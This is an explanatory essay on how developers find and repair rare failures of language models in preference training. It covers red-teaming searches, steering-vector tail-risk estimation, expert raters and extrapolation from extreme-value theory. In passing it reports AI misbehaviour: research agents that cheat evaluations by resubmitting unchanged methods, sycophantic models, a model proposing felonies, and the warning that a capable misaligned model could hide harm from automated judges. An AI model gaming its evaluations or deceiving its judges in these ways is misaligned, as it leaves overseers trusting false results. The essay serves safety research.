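Low regret doesn't rule out a rare failure, so a developer has to look for the failure separately and add it to the comparisons. Five procedures can help. Most of them give raters more informative pairs, which does little good if raters can't see what is wrong with an output.

| Procedure | If the model seldom produces the failure | If raters seldom notice it |
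|---|---|---|
| Search for prompts that elicit it | Helps, because the failure rate is higher on those prompts | Raters still miss it |
| Sample many responses and screen them | Helps, because people read only the suspicious ones | Helps only if the screen recognises what raters miss |
| Write failing responses and pair them with good ones | Helps, because every pair is informative | Helps only if the writer supplies the label |
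| Send a random subset to better raters | The subset seldom contains the failure | Helps |
| Design the comparisons in advance | Helps if the model's features mark the failure | Teaches the raters' mistake more precisely |

### Searching for prompts

In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022), one language model wrote test questions, the target model answered them, and a classifier picked out the bad answers. This method uncovered tens of thousands of failures, though the paper doesn't claim that it finds every important one.

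In *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character*, Rahn, Qi and colleagues (2026) argue that fixed sets of test prompts are too small to reveal rare failures. Methods that optimise the wording of a single prompt find prompts that nobody is likely to type. Rahn and colleagues therefore use two algorithms to search for whole categories of ordinary prompts.

1. Sample prompts from random categories and score the target model's responses with a reward model that recognises violations of one principle, such as not supporting illegal behaviour.
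2. Keep the five worst responses found so far.
3. Have a language model describe what their prompts have in common.
4. Write new prompts that share some or all of these attributes, and repeat.

Each run sent 102,400 prompts to the target model. In every setting tested, both algorithms found categories with much worse responses than random sampling found with the same number of prompts. For example, Claude Opus 4.1 often proposed felonies, such as staging accidents for insurance money, when asked for short lists of business ideas in the unofficial but legal "grey market" for cars.

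If a search finds prompts on which the dangerous dose appears in 10% of responses, 1,000 comparisons on those prompts would contain about 180 informative pairs. The same number of ordinary comparisons would contain 0.2 on average. But a search can find only failures that its reward model detects. Rahn and colleagues also used that reward model to measure success, so some of the improvement may come from exploiting its errors. They leave training on the discovered prompts to future work.

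If the model fails every time on the prompts that a search finds, the developer needs a good response from another source to make the pairs informative.

### Sampling many responses and screening them

Suppose a failure appears in one of every million responses, and the developer samples 3.2 million. On average, 3.2 of them contain the failure. An automatic screen that catches 80% of failures flags about 2.6 of these. If the screen also flags 0.1% of sound responses by mistake, that adds another 3,200, so only about one in 1,250 of the responses people have to read is a real failure.

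At one minute each, the reading takes about 53 hours. The screen also has an 8% chance of catching nothing. If readers recognise only 44% of the real cases, the notice rate measured in *EduPanel*, they find about one.

Screening still saves a lot of labels. Comparing the same 3.2 million responses in pairs would take 1.6 million labels and produce about three informative pairs. Screening also works much better for less rare failures. At the dangerous dose's rate of 1 in 10,000, the screen would flag 256 real cases along with the 3,200 false alarms.

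In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) reduce the sampling needed by making failures more common. They add a vector to the model's internal activations to push it towards harmful answers. To correct for this change, they weight each harmful response by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one.

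Suppose the original model gives the dangerous dose once in 10,000 responses and the altered model gives it once in 10. About 50 of 500 responses from the altered model will contain the dose. If each has a weight of 0.001, the estimated failure rate is 50 × 0.001 / 500, or 1 in 10,000. A sample of 500 responses from the original model would have about a 5% chance of containing the dose.

Angell and colleagues tested five models on 313 harmful requests. When they took only the most likely response to each request, Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them. When they sampled 10,000 responses per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74%. Their method generally matched brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The saving is much smaller than in the example above, presumably because real weights vary between responses.

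The altered model's failures could also serve as the bad responses in constructed pairs. However, the altered model may make different mistakes from the original, and the method depends on an automated judge to recognise failures. Angell and colleagues warn that such judges make errors and that a capable misaligned model might produce harm that they miss.

### Writing the pairs

A developer who has a failing response, or can write one, can pair it with a good response to the same prompt. In the dangerous dose example, 1,000 such pairs provide as many informative comparisons as 5 million passively sampled ones. The developer knows which response is faulty and can label the pairs without relying on ordinary raters to notice the failure. If ordinary raters label the pairs instead, the notice rate matters as much as before.

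The two responses should differ only in the failure. The earlier reward model has one feature for exactness and another for the wrong dose. If the good answer gives 5 mg and the bad one 50 mg, only the wrong-dose feature differs, so only its weight changes. If the good answer instead tells the patient to ask a pharmacist, both features differ. If both weights start at zero and the labels imply a gap of 3 points, each weight falls to −1.5. The correct dose then scores 1.5 points below the referral because it is also exact. At β = 0.2, the odds that the model gives the correct dose instead of referring the patient to a pharmacist fall by a factor of about 1,800.

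Failures written for the comparisons may also differ from the model's own. If they do, the model learns to avoid answers it would never have given, and its real failure may remain.

Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026) automated a similar repair in *A3*, but they fine-tuned the model on good answers instead of comparisons. Their system starts from one example of a failure.

1. An agent proposes a hypothesis about which prompts trigger the failure.
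2. It generates 20 prompts that should trigger it and 20 harmless counterparts, and tests the target model on both.
3. It uses the results to propose new hypotheses. Zhang, Sleight and Benton ran ten rounds, with five or six hypotheses in each.
4. It sets some hypotheses aside for testing and trains the model on the rest, mixed with ordinary training data.

The harmless prompts guard against overcorrection. In the sycophancy experiment, a user rejected a correct answer in the harmful prompts and pointed out a real mistake in the harmless ones. After training, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model gave way to a mistaken user on 5.3% of prompts from the hypotheses set aside, and behaved wrongly on 1.1% of the harmless ones. A Llama 3.1 model improved much less. It lost other abilities more easily, so the agent used 85% of the training budget to preserve them.

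### Better raters for a random subset

If raters overlook a failure, the developer can have some comparisons judged by experts, by raters with more time, or by raters with an AI assistant. The developer should choose at least some of these comparisons at random. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) describes a system in which people check the cases where an AI rater is less confident. This makes good use of their time, but they never see failures that the AI confidently overlooks.

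A random subset of 2,500 comparisons would contain about 50 informative pairs for a fault that appears in 1% of responses. If the experts find the fault in all 50 and the ordinary raters caught it in 15, the ordinary raters' notice rate is about 30%, with a standard error of 6 or 7 percentage points. The same subset would contain an average of only 0.5 informative pairs for the dangerous dose.

Adding the experts' labels to the others may not repair the failure. Suppose experts always notice the dangerous dose, while ordinary raters notice it 10% of the time and prefer the faulty response in 54.5% of informative pairs. If experts label 5% of these pairs, the faulty response still wins 52% overall. At β = 0.2, training then raises the number of dangerous doses from 1,000 a day to about 1,500. Experts would have to label more than 9% of the pairs for training to reduce the number. The developer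 therefore needs to give expert labels extra weight or use them to improve the ordinary raters' instructions.

An AI assistant can raise every rater's notice rate more cheaply. If a rater notices 10% of failures, an assistant flags 60%, and their misses are independent, together they catch 64%. But their misses may not be independent, and raters may check less carefully once they have help. If raters who used to catch 44% of failures stop checking and rely on an assistant that flags 40%, the notice rate falls to 40%.

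*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) suggests showing raters model-written critiques, but warns that persuasive explanations could lead them to always defer to the model. Sending people only the hard cases can also make the AI's help less reliable. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, the AI did significantly worse than human raters on the cases that people received. Its search results and quotations might still have helped them, but its conclusions could have misled them.

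Two studies of other annotation tasks show that these concerns are reasonable.

- In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025), AI suggestions did not on average improve annotators' F1 score, which counts both missed events and false alarms. The AI added many false alarms, but annotators seldom deleted events, and half of them deleted none.
- In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people checking AI-generated labels had a weak tendency to leave errors uncorrected, which saved them work. Those with a more favourable view of AI left more errors, although over half of the annotators had not answered the survey about their attitudes.

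Neither study involved preference comparisons, and a better assistant could produce better results. Still, a developer should measure the assisted notice rate on planted failures instead of assuming it has gone up.

### Designing comparisons in advance

The hybrid method in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* draws half of each batch from a fixed distribution given by a G-optimal design. This design spreads the comparisons to make the largest uncertainty in any prediction as small as possible.

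Suppose each pair differs in either style or dose, with one feature for each. If we ignore the slope of σ, the variance of a feature's estimate is inversely proportional to the share of comparisons in which that feature differs.

| Comparisons that vary the dose | Relative variance for style | Relative variance for dose |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 5,000 (passive sampling) | 1.0002 | 5,000 |
| 1 in 2 (G-optimal design) | 2 | 2 |

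Estimates of style become somewhat less precise, and estimates of dose become far more precise. Kiefer and Wolfowitz proved that with m features, some design reduces the largest value to m, which is 2 here.

For each prompt, the paper's method first finds a mix of responses that varies the features evenly. It then applies the same principle to decide how often to use each prompt. In the simplified example, if half of the 50,000 comparisons came from this design, about 12,500 of the 50,000 would vary the dose, instead of ten.

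The calculation takes a lot of computation because the developer must solve the first step for every prompt, considering every possible response. For a language model, this would presumably mean choosing from a limited pool of candidates. The paper's summary of its experiments mentions only its other methods, so the design's practical value remains uncertain.

The design doesn't help if raters notice the dangerous dose only 10% of the time. The extra comparisons make it almost certain that training will increase the failure. With only ten informative pairs, training might have avoided this by chance.

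### How many clean samples a repair needs

After the repair, the developer can sample responses from the new model and look for the failure. If its rate is q, the chance of finding none in n independent samples is

(1 − q)ⁿ ≈ e^(−qn)

If failures occur at rate q, the chance of seeing none in n independent samples is 5% when qn is about 3. A developer who sees no failures can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 3/n. For 30,000 samples, which the released model writes in about four minutes, that limit is 1 in 10,000. The dangerous dose already appeared at that rate before the repair, so a clean result is only weak evidence that the repair helped.

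If the checker catches only a share s of failures, the bound becomes 3/(s · n). With 30,000 clean samples, it rises to 1.25 in 10,000 at s = 80% and to 2.3 in 10,000 at s = 44%. If the checker can't recognise the failure at all, a clean test provides no evidence about it.

This kind of test is impractical for catastrophes. The earlier target of a 95% chance of a year without a failure requires a failure rate below 1.4 in 100 billion. To support a claim that the rate is that low, we would need more than 200 billion samples without a failure, or about 58 years of the released model's output.

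The samples must also be independent draws from the prompts that users send. A developer who takes 10,000 responses to each of three prompts has 30,000 samples but has tested only three prompts. If the failure always appears on one prompt in 10,000 and never on the others, the developer will almost certainly miss it. With one response to each of 30,000 different prompts, the developer would find it about 95% of the time.

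### Forecasting rare failures at deployment scale

Jones and colleagues try to learn more from a small test by measuring how close each prompt comes to causing a failure. The method has four steps.

1. Estimate the elicitation probability p of each test prompt, which is the chance that a response to it contains the failure.
2. Convert each probability into a score, −log(−log p).
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line between each score and the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least as high.
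4. Extend the line to the number of prompts expected after release.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, which describes how the largest values in a sample grow with sample size. Suppose the worst prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability p of 0.01%, and the worst in 1,000 has 0.1%. The magnitude of log p has fallen by a quarter, from 4 to 3 in base 10. If the line continues, each further tenfold increase in prompts reduces it by a quarter of its current value.

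| Prompts | Highest elicitation probability | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01% | Test |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | Test |
| 10,000 | 0.6% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 2% | Forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 5% | Forecast |

For requests about dangerous chemicals and biological substances, Jones and colleagues used 100 to 1,000 test prompts to forecast the probability for the worst prompt among 10,000 to 90,000 deployment prompts. Their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time, and 86% of the time with 900 test prompts and 90,000 deployment prompts. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they give developers false confidence.

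But some forecasts were very far off. Over all settings, the average error was 1.7 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, or a factor of about 50. To save computation, most of these experiments measured the probability of one particular harmful text instead of all harmful responses. In a smaller experiment that sampled full responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku, the method correctly predicted 75% of the time whether the worst prompt's probability would exceed one half.

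They also estimate the chance that at least one response fails when the model answers n prompts once each:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

This can be close to 1 even if no single prompt is likely to cause a failure. A developer who watched only the worst prompt would miss this risk.

The forecast can fail for several reasons. It depends on ten prompts, so a different test sample can change it considerably. Jones and colleagues checked it over at most three orders of magnitude and did not study changes in the kind of prompts users send. The largest elicitation probabilities may also stop following the line. If one prompt in 10,000 always triggers a failure and the rest never do, a test of 1,000 prompts will contain no such prompt about 90% of the time. Every measured probability would then be zero, so there would be no line to extrapolate.

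### Testing on prompts unlike those used for the repair

A repair can work on the prompts the developer used to build it and fail on others. Angell and colleagues had another model reword harmful requests without trying to trick the target model. Phi-4 had about a one-in-a-million chance of responding harmfully to the original wording of one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, but a 19% chance with the worst of 25 rewordings.

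They also used some of these prompts to predict the highest risk among the rest, and the predictions were accurate. But they split the rewordings at random, so both groups almost certainly contained versions of the same questions, which made the test easier than predicting failures on a new subject.

The largest recent experiment on repairs took more precautions. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents looked for ways to train away ten failures, including deception, sycophancy and hallucination. For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 proposed training methods and tried to improve a small model's scores on three to five benchmarks. Each method had about 30 minutes of training on one GPU. The evaluation rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

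The researchers then tested the repairs on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. On that benchmark, the best-scoring method beat the untrained model for all ten failures. The selected repairs also reduced nearly all the failures in conversations run by Petri, an automated auditing tool, and worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. When the agents optimised for only one benchmark, the improvement did not generalise. These results are good evidence for using several kinds of prompts in a repair and keeping another kind for the test.

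Anthropic reports in its summary that the automated methods closed 85% of the gap between the original model and a perfect score on deception, compared with 20% for human researchers. The comparison favours the agents because the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing results. The agents' score was also the best of roughly 150, so it probably includes some luck.

When failures are rare, an ineffective repair can easily pass a test by luck. If a repair leaves the failure rate at 1 in 10,000, there is a 5% chance that a test of 30,000 samples will show no failures. If a developer tests 20 such repairs, there is a 64% chance that at least one passes. Chen, Wen and Kirchner found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and in 26 of these the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a better score. A developer should therefore test the chosen repair again on fresh samples.

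In *A3*, the repaired model was sycophantic on only 5.3% of the prompts that the agent had set aside, but on 42% of an established outside benchmark for sycophancy, down from 68%. The tests differ in difficulty, so the 5.3% and 42% figures aren't directly comparable. But a developer who saw only the first might think the problem was nearly solved.

Changing the prompts doesn't help if the checker has the same blind spot as the training data. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns of systematic errors that neither people nor AI agents notice, which would leave developers falsely confident that a repair had worked. A pharmacist or a dose-checking tool would be a more independent check than the judge that labelled the repair data.

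All of these repairs also start from a failure someone has already identified. Chen, Wen and Kirchner point out that their agents have nothing to optimise when a failure is unknown or too rare to have a benchmark. They suggest training a model to predict new failures from those of earlier models, but nobody has yet shown that this works. Jones and colleagues suggest continuing to measure the highest elicitation probability after release. If it starts to rise on real users' prompts, the developer may have time to act before the failure becomes common.
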